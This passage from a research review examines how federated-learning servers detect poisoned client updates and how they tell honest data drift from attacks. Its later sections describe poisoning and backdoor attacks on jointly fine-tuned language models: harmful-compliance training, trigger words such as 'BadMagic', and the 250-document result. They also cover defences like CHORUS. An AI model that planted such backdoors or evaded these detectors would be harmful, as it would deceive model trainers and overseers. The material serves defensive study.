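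AUROR also discards many unpoisoned tables, because its clustering method always produces two clusters, even when nobody is attacking. It flagged 568 of the 3,149, or 18 per cent, while the envelope flagged 241, or 7.7 per cent, at its stricter setting. Shen and colleagues had AUROR ignore any feature whose two clusters lay close together, but Marchal and colleagues used all 18 features, which may have worsened AUROR's results.

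They also report a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent for AUROR, measured on a week of tables, which does not fit these results. At that rate, AUROR would have flagged about nine of the 3,149 tables on 16 September, but it flagged 568. Those 568 alone are 3 per cent of all the tables in that week. AUROR's precision of about 70 per cent in the direct-attack tests also fits the 18 per cent rate that the count implies, but not a rate of 0.3 per cent. The count is therefore more believable than the reported rate.

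Losing honest tables harmed the detector less than changing the rule did. The average pair in the comparison moved by only 0.14 categories after the envelope removed 241 tables, and by 0.26 after AUROR removed 568.

The envelope's perfect score also needs qualifying because, although it learned only from honest tables, the researchers chose its 18 features after studying the two attacks in the test. They hope it will catch new attacks, but these tests cannot show that. It can detect much smaller additions. When 50 clients shared the direct attack, each poisoned table held a fiftieth of the false launches, fewer than 300 for the Teams pair. The envelope caught all 50 tables for four of the targets and 49 for the fifth. A lone attacker who needs to add the full number therefore has little chance of hiding it from this filter.

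The direct-attack tests used a contamination setting of 5 per cent, but the researchers later ran the live system at 0.1 per cent. The best evidence on the direct attack at the live setting is the April trial, in which the envelope caught 99.5 per cent of a mixture of attacks.

### One real attack among 40,000 tables

Precision, the share of flagged tables that are in fact poisoned, depends on how common poisoning is:

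precision = poisoned tables flagged ÷ (poisoned tables flagged + honest tables flagged)

The envelope's precision was 85 to 87 per cent against the direct attack and at least 99.7 per cent against the attack through unrelated pairs. In both tests almost a third of the tables were poisoned. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision misleads when a test contains far more attacks than real life does. With one attacker, the same filters would do much worse, even if they never missed:

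| Filter | Tables | Poisoned | Honest tables flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope, 5% contamination, as tested | 3,149 | 1,000 | about 160 | about 86% |
| Envelope, 5% contamination, one attack | 3,149 | 1 | about 241 | 0.4% |
| AUROR, one attack | 3,149 | 1 | about 568 | 0.2% |
| Envelope, 0.1% contamination, one attack | 40,000 | 1 | about 40 | 2.4% |

The last row is close to the live system, which received more than 40,000 tables a day. A false positive rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 40 false alarms a day, so a single real attack would be one of 41 flags that day. If an attack came once every 100 days, an investigator would see about 4,000 false alarms for each real attack.

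People tend to overlook this because they judge an alarm by the detector's error rate and forget how rare attacks are. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy, and Stefan Axelsson applied it to intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still raised about one false alarm per hundred harmless events, and only rare exceptions raised as few as one per thousand. The envelope is among the best by that standard, yet 40 of its 41 flags would be false. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false alarms on a live stream from many clients than its developers had expected, which they traced to the base rate.

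The harm from low precision depends on what the operator does with a flag. If the server only drops the flagged table for that day, a false alarm does little harm, and the filter can stop an attack without anyone knowing which of the 41 flagged tables was poisoned. But the intruder is still on the compromised computer, and finding that computer would require someone to examine about 40 innocent machines every day. Where an automatic filter is not precise enough, Marchal and colleagues recommend a managed monitoring service, with people to check the results.

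### Three months without retraining

The live trial ran from 5 July to 5 October 2020. The researchers had fitted the envelope to more than 250,000 tables from one week in June and did not refit it, although the server rebuilt the global model every day. The filter flagged 20 to 80 tables a day, or 0.05 to 0.2 per cent of the total. These tables were slightly smaller than average and held 0.02 to 0.15 per cent of all launches. The daily share fluctuated more between mid-July and early August, which the researchers put down to holidays, but it showed no trend.

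They concluded that the filter seemed immune to concept drift. One likely reason is that the categories are fixed shares of all launches. Category 6 always holds about 0.0009 per cent of the network's launches, whatever software people use, so the share of a typical honest table that falls in it should stay about the same from month to month. Infrequent retraining also gives an attacker fewer opportunities to poison the filter itself.

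However, a steady false-alarm rate does not prove that the filter kept detecting attacks equally well. The researchers knew of no attacks during the trial and report no simulated ones, so the daily figures show only how often the filter flagged presumably genuine tables. A filter that discarded 40 tables at random every day would have produced equally steady figures and caught one attack in a thousand. The April and September tests did measure detection, but each used tables from only three days after the training data ended. The researchers could have tested whether a three-month-old envelope still catches poisoned tables by poisoning copies of new tables at intervals and running them through the filter.

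### The clients that the filter kept flagging

Some tens of clients sent between 10 and 45 flagged tables each during the 93 days. The researchers examined 20 of the regularly flagged clients and found an explanation for all but one:

| What the client was doing | Clients |
|---|---|
| Servers running repeated maintenance tasks | 5 |
| Running rare, harmless software that starts many programs | 4 |
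| Newly installed detector software, with no known behaviour yet | 3 |
| Installing or updating software, or troubleshooting | 3 |
| Undergoing penetration tests, in which hired testers attack a system | 2 |
| Unusual work by the user, such as analysing malware | 1 |
| A fault that started the same program over and over | 1 |
| Nothing unusual | 1 |

Fifteen of the 20 were doing legitimate work that few other computers do often. Servers start more programs than personal computers do and start the same ones repeatedly, so a server's genuine table can resemble one in which an attacker has raised a single count.

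Marchal and colleagues argue that leaving out such tables can improve the detector. If the server merged the tables from a penetration test, the detector would learn to treat the testers' attacks as more normal, and a real intruder could use the same launches. The argument is strong for the malware analyst and the two clients under test. It is fairly strong for the faulty machine, because an operator would want an alarm about the fault.

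The case for filtering is weaker for servers. Their maintenance launches are harmless, but if the global model leaves them out, it may keep raising alarms about them on those servers. The researchers accept these occasional false alarms in exchange for a stricter detector. They suggest lists of permitted launches, or a separate global model for servers. A separate model would compare servers with other servers, but even fewer clients could then confirm each rare pair.

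The three clients with malicious programs are also weak evidence that the filter reacted to real attacks during the trial. They show little about its ability to catch falsified tables, because their own tables accurately recorded what had happened on those machines and nobody knows how many similar clients the filter missed.

According to Patel, most flagged tables were single submissions from different clients, probably caused by an unusual event on one day, and those clients' later tables passed. An attacker who submitted one false table and then returned to honest reporting would leave the same record. The researchers looked closely only at clients that the filter had flagged repeatedly.

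## Detectors that try to tell changed data from poisoned data

The filter on the launch detector checked each day's table separately, so it could not distinguish an unusual day from a single falsified table. Other detectors use more evidence, such as a client's earlier submissions, other clients' submissions, or test examples that the server holds. All of them measure how unusual a submission is, but a submission from an honest client whose data have just changed is also unusual.

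### Forecasting a client from its own past

Honest training tends to move a model in a regular way from round to round. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, built a filter called FLANDERS on this regularity. The server arranges the local models of a round in a table Θ, with a column for each client and a row for each weight, and forecasts the next table from the last one:

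forecast of Θₜ = A · Θₜ₋₁ · B

A describes how the weights change together, and B describes how the clients change together. The server fits both to recent rounds. A client's anomaly score is the squared distance between the model it sends and the forecast. The server merges the k models with the lowest scores and ignores the others for that round.

With one client and one weight, A and B reduce to a single factor. If the client last sent 2.00 and the factor is 1.02, the forecast is 2.04. A submission of 2.05 scores 0.0001, and a submission of 2.40 scores about 0.13. The second submission would get the same score whether an attacker wrote it or the client's data changed overnight.

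To check that honest clients are more predictable than malicious ones, Gabrielli and colleagues followed one of each through 50 rounds of training on handwritten digits. Under each of four attacks, the honest client's models carried more information about the models that followed them than the malicious client's did. But the honest client's images never changed, so the test could not show whether an honest client remains predictable when its data drift.

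The main experiments used four image datasets and 100 clients, all of which took part in every round. The attacker chose again each round which clients to corrupt, so many poisoned models came from clients that had been honest until then. This makes the results more relevant to a first offence than most. With 20 malicious clients, FLANDERS caught all of them and no honest ones under three of the four attacks. Against the fourth, which searches for the most damaging submission, it caught all of them on CIFAR-100, 58 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 13 per cent on the two simplest datasets. Discarding 20 clients at random would have caught 20 per cent. On the two simplest datasets, the filter also discarded 22 per cent of the honest clients, or about 17 of 80.

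In all of these tests the filter's precision equals its recall (the share of poisoned models it caught), which happens when the server discards exactly as many models as there are attackers. The researchers therefore seem to have set k to the number of honest clients, which an operator would not know. A server that always discarded 20 of 100 models would lose at least 19 honest ones in a round with a single attacker. Gabrielli and colleagues also describe a cutoff on the score itself, which would suit a single attacker better.

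FLANDERS can flag a client's first poisoned model if the client also took part in the previous round. Otherwise, the server has no forecast for that client and measures how far its model is from the current global model. On a phone keyboard with millions of users, almost no client would have taken part in the previous round, so the filter would penalise clients for differing from the global model, whatever the reason.

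When the server flags a client's model, it replaces that model in its records with an earlier one from the same client or with the global model. This prevents an attacker from making poisoned models seem normal by repeating them, and it lets a client back in as soon as its submissions look normal. But if a client's data have changed permanently, its models will keep differing from forecasts based on the old data, and submitting similar models repeatedly will not make the server more likely to accept them.

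An older filter, FLDetector, averages a client's suspicion scores over several rounds. In the same experiments, it caught about 20 per cent of the malicious clients, no better than chance. Gabrielli and colleagues explain that it cannot recognise a poisoned model from a client that has been honest so far. Averaging helps against a persistent attacker, but a single bad submission barely changes the average.

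### Watching the losses that clients report

A server can also follow a single number for each client. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, published in January 2026, each client reports its training loss, meaning its average error on its own data, along with its update. The server calculates

relative change = |new loss − last loss| ÷ (last loss + a tiny constant)

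The server treats a client as suspicious if it sees a large change, or if it sees almost no change while the loss is still high, since the client may not be training. It then gives the client's updates less weight for a fixed number of rounds. If the client has behaved normally by the end of those rounds, it regains its full weight.

The test had five clients, one of them malicious, and ran for 20 rounds on handwritten digits. After a warm-up period, the malicious client began to misreport its loss. Final accuracy was 84 per cent with the defence and 41 per cent with plain averaging. The study gives no detection rate or false positive rate, and it does not explain the 41 per cent. Plain averaging ignores the reported losses, so a false report alone could not have harmed the model.

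Concept drift is a serious problem for this method. If an honest client's data change and its loss jumps from 0.2 to 0.5, the relative change is 1.5, which may well trigger the alarm. An attacker who controls a client also controls the loss it reports, so the method is more likely to catch an honest client that reports a real change than an attacker who knows what the server monitors. Reducing a client's weight is also weak protection against model poisoning, since the proof that no weighted average is safe applies to any nonzero weight.

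### A profile of honest updates

A client without a history can still be compared with its peers. GShield, which Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, presented in December 2025, learns what honest updates look like during opening rounds in which it assumes that nobody is attacking. The server measures how closely the directions of the clients' updates agree, using only the last layer of the network. It sorts the clients into two clusters and treats the larger, denser one as honest. From that cluster it records the average similarity μ and the standard deviation σ. In later rounds it merges an update only if

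|similarity − μ| ÷ σ ≤ cutoff

If μ is 0.80, σ is 0.05 and the cutoff is 2, the server accepts an update with a similarity of 0.74 and rejects one with 0.60. It can reject a client's first poisoned update because the profile describes honest clients in general.

The experiments had 50 clients, of which half took part in each round. Between 5 and 25 per cent were malicious and relabelled one class of their data as another, which is data poisoning. Sameera and colleagues did not measure how many attackers GShield caught or how many honest clients it rejected. They measured how much of the attacked class the global model still recognised. The table shows the results after five opening rounds without an attack, next to the best of four other defences (Krum, the median, a trimmed mean and a clustering method called FLAME):

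| Dataset | GShield, 5% malicious | Best other, 5% malicious | GShield, 25% malicious | Best other, 25% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet traffic | 79.5% | 36.2% | 76.8% | 0.2% |
| Network intrusions | 91.1% | 86.3% | 83.7% | 59.9% |
| Clothing images | 95.9% | 95.6% | 92.3% | 88.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 99.2% | 97.0% | 97.9% | 87.3% |

GShield's advantage is small when attackers are few, except on darknet traffic. But there, every method did worse with 5 per cent of clients malicious than with 10 per cent, which suggests that chance differences between runs were large. Five per cent of 50 clients is two or three attackers, so even these tests do not cover a single attacker.

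The clustering in the opening rounds always splits clients into two groups, even though the method assumes that all of them are honest then. Honest clients with unusual data can therefore end up in the smaller group, and the profile leaves them out from the start.

The profile may also go out of date. Honest updates agree less as the model converges, and drift that reaches clients at different times would lower their similarity further. If the average similarity of honest updates fell from 0.80 to 0.65, a typical honest client would be three standard deviations from the old profile, and the server would reject that client. Sameera and colleagues leave continually updating the profile to future work. Updating would help with drift but would also give an attacker a chance to influence the profile.

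### Test examples made by the server

Some servers judge a local model by running it on their own examples. FLTrust requires a small set of real, trustworthy data for this, which the operator of a private system may not have. SafeFL, introduced in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), makes artificial examples instead.

In SafeFL, the server saves the global models from the first 25 or 30 rounds. It then creates 100 artificial examples and adjusts them until training a saved global model on them produces roughly the global model from 15 rounds later. The examples need not look like anyone's real data, as long as training on them has a similar effect. From then on, the server measures every local model's loss on these examples. One version of SafeFL flags every client whose loss is above the median. The other groups the losses into clusters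 and flags all clients outside the largest cluster.

Dou and colleagues tested both versions on five sets of images, with 100 to 400 clients. They also ran the detectors with no attackers at all, which is the closest of their tests to a system with a single one. Since every client in that test was honest, every flag was a false positive:

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Honest clients flagged, no attack |
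|---|---|---|
| FLDetector | the client's own past | 32–48% |
| FLAME | clusters of similar updates | 35–44% |
| FLTrust | the server's own real data | 11–25% |
| SafeFL, clustering version | artificial test examples | 0–2% |

By default, the same 30 per cent of clients attacked in every round. The clustering version classified 94 to 100 per cent of clients correctly across six attacks, including backdoors. FLDetector did much better here than in the FLANDERS experiments, probably because the attackers did not change between rounds.

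The columns for false positives and missed attackers appear to be swapped in the published table, because the accuracy figures add up only if they are. With the columns switched back, the clustering version wrongly flagged up to 9 per cent of honest clients and missed up to 10 per cent of malicious ones. The median version's figures cannot be right. It flags half of all clients by design, so its accuracy without an attack should be about 50 per cent, but the table gives 92 to 99 per cent.

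With 10 per cent of clients malicious, the clustering version was 97 to 99 per cent accurate against three attacks on CIFAR-10. A detector that labelled every client honest would have been 90 per cent accurate in that test, and would be 99 per cent accurate with one attacker among 100 clients. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a detector catches a lone attacker, and the false positive rate matters more. Even at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a server with 40,000 clients would wrongly discard about 400 submissions in every round.

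SafeFL needs no history for a client, and it ignores a flagged model only for the current round, so it can respond to one bad submission. It is weak in an online system because it makes the examples only once, in round 25 or 30 of runs that lasted 1,000 to 2,000 rounds. Suppose a keyboard's examples date from before 2020 and favour "beer" after "corona". Models from the first phones to learn "virus" would then have a higher loss on those examples than models from phones that had learned nothing new. The server could make new examples from recent global models, but any poison already in those models could affect the test.

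### Removing every client that has drifted

A server could also stop trying to tell changed data from poisoned data. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García, May 2026) proposes this. Under its definition, a client "presents client drift" if its data are distributed differently from the pooled data of all the other clients. This covers more than change over time, since a children's hospital in a network of general hospitals would fit the definition from the first day onward.

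The server cannot see the data, so it compares the local models of each pair of clients:

divergence = |wᵢ − wⱼ| ÷ [(|wᵢ| + |wⱼ|) / 2]

If two models have lengths of 9 and 11 and lie 2 apart, their divergence is 2/10 = 0.2. When a client differs from the others by more than some threshold, which the proposal does not specify, the server can remove it from that round of training. The proposal also mentions grouping similar clients instead.

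The case for removal is that it protects the global model whether a client's data has changed or been poisoned. Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García count accidental damage as poisoning too, and give the example of a hospital whose scanner differs from the others or has worn out. Images from a failing scanner can harm the model as much as deliberately falsified ones, and the server can exclude them without establishing intent. Removal is sensible where all the clients are supposed to measure the same thing in the same way. A mistaken removal also does little harm if it lasts one round and the hospital learns that something is wrong with its equipment.

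Removing an unusual client does much more harm when its data is right. Suppose ten hospitals share a model and one buys a new kind of scanner, which the other nine will buy over the next two years. Its images differ from everyone else's, so the server removes that hospital. The global model then learns nothing about the new scanner while the second and third hospitals install theirs. Once most of the hospitals have switched, the server may start removing those that still use the old one. The rule favors whatever kind of data the majority has at the moment, and it most delays learning from the clients whose data could have prepared the others.

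The one experiment measures neither effect, because it included no attack and no change in the data. It divided 50,000 synthetic cancer records among ten clients by country, about 5,000 each, and checked for drift once before training. The clients were similar to begin with, and the server flagged none of them. Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García leave clients with differing data to future work.

One proposal for data that arrive in batches is to repeat the check every few rounds. This saves computation, but a server that checks every tenth round would examine a lone poisoned submission only one time in ten.

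### When honest clients change at different times

Research on concept drift in federated learning attributes a client's unusual updates to changes in its data rather than to poisoning. In *Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift*, Jothimurugesan, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) studied drift that reaches some clients earlier than others. They found that a single global model performs poorly under such drift, because for a while some clients need the old model and others the new one. They instead keep several global models and move clients between groups as the clients' data change.

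Separate models would also limit the harm from a wrong guess. If the server puts the hospital with the new scanner in its own group, the hospital loses the benefit of the others' updates but still gets a model that fits its images, and the next hospital to switch scanners can join it. If the client is an attacker, it poisons a model that nobody else uses. But this protection lasts only while the attacker is alone in its group, and a group of one or two clients may have too little data to train a good model. The study covered only drift in honest clients' data, so it does not show how well its grouping would work against a malicious client.

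Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, studied drift and poisoning in the same experiments. Their attacker feeds a learner false data that imitate drift, so that the learner adapts to a change that never happened. The false data may be scattered examples or a coherent set that looks like a new pattern. Ordinary drift detectors cannot tell either from a real change, so Korycki and Krawczyk trained a detector to react less to corrupted examples. The detector works on a single stream of data that the learner can read. A federated server has only the models trained on such streams, which makes its task harder.

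None of the federated detectors above was tested on that combination. FLANDERS, SafeFL, GShield and the loss-trend method were all tested against attackers, but on fixed datasets, so any reported false positive rates are for honest clients that differ from each other but do not change. Marchal and colleagues came closer with the launch detector, whose clients drifted during three months of live use, but they simulated their attacks on other days. A direct test would let some honest clients change early, poison one other client in the same round, and count how often the server rejects each kind of client.

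### Evidence that arrives after the round

From the submissions of one round alone, a server may be unable to separate an honest outlier from a liar, as the example of two identical-looking situations proved. Later events or an outside check can separate them:

| Evidence | If the data really changed | If a client lied once | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | the client sends something similar again | its next submission looks normal | the client's next round |
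| Corroboration | other clients start to report the change | no other client reports it | when the change reaches another client |
| Check of the source data | an investigator finds the new software or scanner | the investigator finds no such thing | when someone has examined the client |

The server can leave a suspicious submission out of the current round and accept the change only if the same client or another one reports it again. An attacker who can submit only once then achieves nothing. For a neural network, the server should merge the newer submission and discard the old one, because the client trained the old one from an outdated global model.

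In the launch detector, where every client reports daily, waiting for a change to recur would delay an honest change by a day. The server would permanently leave out honest events that never recur, such as a one-day software installation, but this does little harm because a detector hardly needs to learn about something that happened once. However, waiting for recurrence does not stop an intruder who keeps control of the computer.

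The wait would be far too long on phones. At the scale of Google's Japanese keyboard, a given phone would take part again after about 5,500 rounds on average, or ten weeks.

Corroboration is harder for a lone attacker to fake because it has to come from another client. How long it takes depends on how many clients could notice the change. Suppose each of them has a 1 per cent chance of first reporting it in any given round. With 99 other clients, the chance that at least one confirms the change is 63 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after three. If only two other clients use the program, the chance takes about 35 rounds to reach 50 per cent. Confirmation would therefore take longest for rare pairs of programs, which the intruder in the launch-detector study wanted to exploit.

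Corroboration shows that something happened, but not that the model should learn to accept it. A worm spreading through an office, for example, would make many machines report the same new program launches. All the reports would be true, but a detector that learned to accept them as normal would stop raising alarms about the worm.

If someone has access to the client machine, checking its source data can show whether the data was poisoned or merely changed, without waiting for another round. Marchal and colleagues explained why almost all the repeatedly flagged clients they examined had been flagged. A company can examine a few of its own computers, and a hospital can ask a technician about a scanner. The operator of a phone keyboard cannot read what people typed, and remote attestation does not verify that text.

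An operator who cannot check a change in time has to decide whether it is worse to accept a poisoned report or delay an honest one. In the launch detector, a false report that silences an alarm may hide a break-in, while delaying an honest report causes some unnecessary alarms for a few more days. The server could therefore delay only changes that would make a suspicious launch look ordinary, and accept the rest at once. Delay does more harm in a medical model, which may miss patients with a new disease, than in a keyboard model, where learning a new word late merely annoys users.

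## Language models trained by many participants

Large language models predict the next word as a phone keyboard does, but with billions of weights instead of millions, and people rely on them for far more than typing. Organisations that cannot pool their data have begun to fine-tune such models together, and strangers have trained one from scratch over the internet.

### Fine-tuning with small add-on matrices

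Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of the behaviour someone wants. Sending billions of weights in every round would be slow, so clients usually rely on low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes the original weights W₀ and trains two narrow matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

Here α is a fixed scaling factor, and r, the rank, is the length of each matrix's shorter side. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights. At rank 8, B and A together have 16,000 entries, and the client trains and sends only those. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, give 16.8 million entries at rank 32 for a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 6.7 billion weights, which is 0.25 per cent of the number of weights in the model.

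Researchers call these matrices an adapter. The server averages their entries like any other weights, so the arithmetic of model replacement applies to them too.

### Clients that teach a model to answer harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests to explain how to commit insurance fraud. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, tested whether a few clients could undermine this training. Seven of their ten clients trained Llama 2 on real conversations with chatbots. The other three used data poisoning, training it on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. The server picked three clients in each of 100 rounds, so the malicious clients supplied about 90 of the 300 local models.

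The researchers then sent the global model harmful requests, and a second language model, MD-Judge, classified the replies as safe or unsafe. The attackers' examples came either from a public dataset or from a language model that wrote them automatically:

| What the server did | Safe replies, public examples | Safe replies, generated examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 66% | 66% |
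| Plain average | 26% | 11% |
| Median | 24% | 14% |
| Trimmed mean | 26% | 10% |
| Krum | 28% | 17% |
| Repair with existing data | 44% | 34% |
| Repair with data from another language model | 84% | 83% |
| Repair with data from the model itself | 73% | 73% |

The attack hardly changed how helpful the model was on ordinary requests. Three other robust rules did no better than those in the table. Ye and colleagues explain that honest and malicious clients both teach the model to answer in detail without refusing, so their updates are similar. The small rounds probably also contributed to the rules' failure, since Krum's proof requires at least five submissions to tolerate one dishonest client and this server received three. In about 18 per cent of rounds, attackers would have supplied at least two of the three. But Krum also failed in systems of 50 and 100 clients.

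After the last round, the server repairs the merged model by fine-tuning it for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, which include helpful answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. The server does not have to identify the attacker, so the repair should help against one malicious client as well as three. However, two of the three repairs produced a safer model than training without any attack, so they added safety training as well as undoing damage. The method also depends on knowing what kind of harm to repair. An online system would have to repeat the repair before issuing each new global model.

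In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of attack on the newer Llama 3.1, again with ten clients and 100 rounds. The share of safe replies fell from 76 per cent to 21 per cent with two malicious clients, 15 per cent with three and 7 per cent with four. Two clients caused most of the drop, so one might also do considerable damage, but they did not test that. Even a single malicious client would take part in about 30 of the 100 rounds.

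With three malicious clients, seven robust rules left between 11 and 21 per cent of replies safe. Tao and colleagues reached 66 to 77 per cent with a probe, a simple classifier trained in advance on adapter updates labelled honest or malicious. The server gives a client less weight when the probe classifies its updates as probably malicious. The improvement is large, but the probe was trained on other examples from the same datasets that the attackers used.

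The probe is less suited to a client that turns malicious late. Its precision declines as training changes the global model, so two of the three versions stop updating their ratings after round 20. A client that an intruder takes over in round 50 would therefore keep its good rating. The third version avoids this by having each client train a second adapter just for the check, but this works only if the client follows instructions.

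### Backdoors in jointly trained models

Chen and colleagues studied backdoors instead. Ten clients took part in every round, and up to four of them attacked from the first round on. The attackers poisoned half their data and enlarged their updates by a factor of 1.2, far less than the factor of ten needed to offset averaging over ten clients. In one test, they tried to make Llama 2 insult users whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. With plain averaging of the updates, the model did so 44 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on the type of trigger.

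Two older defences caught fewer than a quarter of the malicious clients and flagged about half of the honest ones. FedGraph, the researchers' own defence, caught 95.5 per cent of the malicious clients and flagged 2.3 per cent of the honest ones. It links clients whose updates point in similar directions in a network, then looks for clients with an unusual position in that network. The attackers share a goal, so their updates resemble each other.

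A lone attacker has no accomplices to resemble. Chen and colleagues give one example in which every honest client had links to the five other honest clients, so a lone attacker without links would have stood out. In another of their examples, the honest clients had no links, so a lone attacker would have looked just like them.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment to a single attacker. The system has no server. Each of 16 participants sends its adapter to three neighbours, which average the adapters they receive with their own. One participant poisoned 15 or 30 per cent of its training data so that the model would refuse any request containing the made-up word "BadMagic". It sent the resulting adapter in all 24 rounds.

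For about the first ten rounds, the neighbours refused such requests no more often than without an attack. Then the refusal rate climbed, averaging 48 to 63 per cent over the last three rounds, depending on the model and data. The attacker's adapter made up a quarter of each neighbour's average, a far larger share than most clients have in a federated system, yet one round had no visible effect. This is fairly good evidence that a single adapter of ordinary size does little, but it doesn't cover enlarged updates, which the attacker did not use.

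Biswas and colleagues' defence, CHORUS, tests how an adapter behaves. The receiver shows it a sample conversation in which a request containing an odd word meets with a refusal, then sends a similar request. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal far more readily than a clean one. A second test looks for a refusal sentence that the adapter has already memorised:

ratio = (gain in the sentence's probability in the received adapter) ÷ (gain in the receiver's own adapter)

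The gain is the increase in the sentence's log-probability after the adapter is given an example containing it. If the gain is 2.0 in the receiver's adapter and 0.1 in the received one, the ratio is 0.05. The sentence was already likely under the received adapter, which suggests that someone trained the adapter to produce it.

The neighbours pool their findings and reject an adapter if either test fails. They caught the attacker in every round, including the first, and rejected at most 4.7 per cent of honest adapters. Refusals of triggered requests fell to 2.2 per cent or less. CHORUS doesn't need a participant's history, so it could stop a participant's first attack. But it tests only for refusals, and it made training take three to four times as long.

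In other designs, participants share something other than adapters. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) describes an attack on a system in which participants exchange answers to maths and coding problems and learn from the better ones. Poisoned answers succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time after as few as 50 iterations. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) considers a model split into consecutive stages, with one participant responsible for each. An attacker who holds a middle stage never sees the text, but no other participant has a copy of that stage to dilute the attacker's changes. This attack also proceeds step by step throughout training.

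### An open training run

The researchers chose the participants in these experiments. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that anyone with the hardware could join. At least 70 participants trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips and earned rewards for useful work through a blockchain network called Bittensor. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes and then uploaded a compressed update.

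A validator, a computer that checks the updates, chooses which ones to merge. The scoring method, Gauntlet, comes from an earlier run with a model of 1.2 billion weights, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, report. The main score is

score = L(θ) − L(θ − β · Δ)

L is the error on a small batch of text, θ the global model, Δ the submitted update and β a small step size. An update that lowers the error from 2.500 to 2.498 scores 0.002. The validator can score only some participants in each round, so it keeps a running rating of each, much like a chess rating. It also assigns each participant particular texts and checks whether the update lowers the error more on those than on random text, which exposes participants who copy someone else's update.

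Covenant merged at most 20 updates per round, and on average 16.9 of the 24.4 that arrived. It scaled them relative to their median length so that no participant could dominate the average by sending a very large update. One participant therefore accounted for about 6 per cent of the average, compared with 0.015 per cent for a phone in a round of 6,500. A participant with a high rating could also contribute in nearly every round.

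These checks favour useful updates, but they are weaker against a participant who behaves well and then cheats once. In the 2025 run, the validator scored five participants per round and merged the updates of the top 15, so it accepted at least ten of the merged updates based on past ratings and a few quick technical checks. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system remains exposed to "a single bad value sent before the peer can be downweighted". Their example is an enormous update, which scaling would shrink, but scaling does not stop an update of normal length that points in a harmful direction. The loss score may also miss a backdoor, because random text almost never contains the trigger.

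Neither paper reports a test with a hostile participant. The 2025 simulations covered one participant who trained on twice as much text and one who had fallen three rounds behind, and in both cases the ratings differed from a normal participant's. Lidin and colleagues also say that equalising the lengths of updates "significantly reduced the impact of byzantine peers", but give no figures. The finished Covenant model did about as well as the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on several standard tests. Any attempt to ruin its general ability therefore failed, but the scores are not evidence of whether it has a backdoor.

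### What 250 documents can do

In one round, a Covenant participant trained on about 11.8 million tokens, or roughly 0.001 per cent of the text in the whole run. Souly, Rando and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) that such a small share is not necessarily harmless. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, and planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger. This took 250 poisoned documents at every model size, while 100 were too few.

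The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training data, compared with 0.0035 per cent for the smallest. The extra clean text did not cancel their effect. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

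The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, and a participant's round in Covenant has room for 11.8 million, 28 times as many. But the result does not carry over directly to a single submission, because Souly and colleagues trained each model in one place and scattered the documents at random throughout training. The model therefore met them at many separate steps, each of which moved the current model a little further towards the backdoor. A client can take many such steps on its own copy, but the shared model receives the result only once, averaged with everyone else's work.

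The researchers' other experiments suggest that this difference matters. When each batch contained more poisoned examples, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. The researchers suspect, but have not confirmed, that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. Later training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero.

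A short burst of poisoned text can still work if nothing dilutes it. Souly and colleagues trained a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights on batches that contained only poisoned text. After four batches, or about 4,000 texts, the model reliably switched from English to German when the trigger appeared. The result was the same whether the model was a quarter of the way through its training or almost finished. In Covenant, each participant averaged the selected updates on its own copy of the model, which would have divided the update from such a burst by about 17.

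It is also unclear how many backdoors would survive the safety training that usually follows. In simulated safety training, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened a backdoor in GPT-3.5, and similar training almost removed one from the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues note that other researchers have seen backdoors survive safety training, particularly in larger models.

### One submission and many users

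None of these experiments tests one participant acting in one round. Biswas and colleagues used one attacker but 24 rounds, and the attacker in the split model also acted repeatedly. The burst of four batches was short but involved no other participants.

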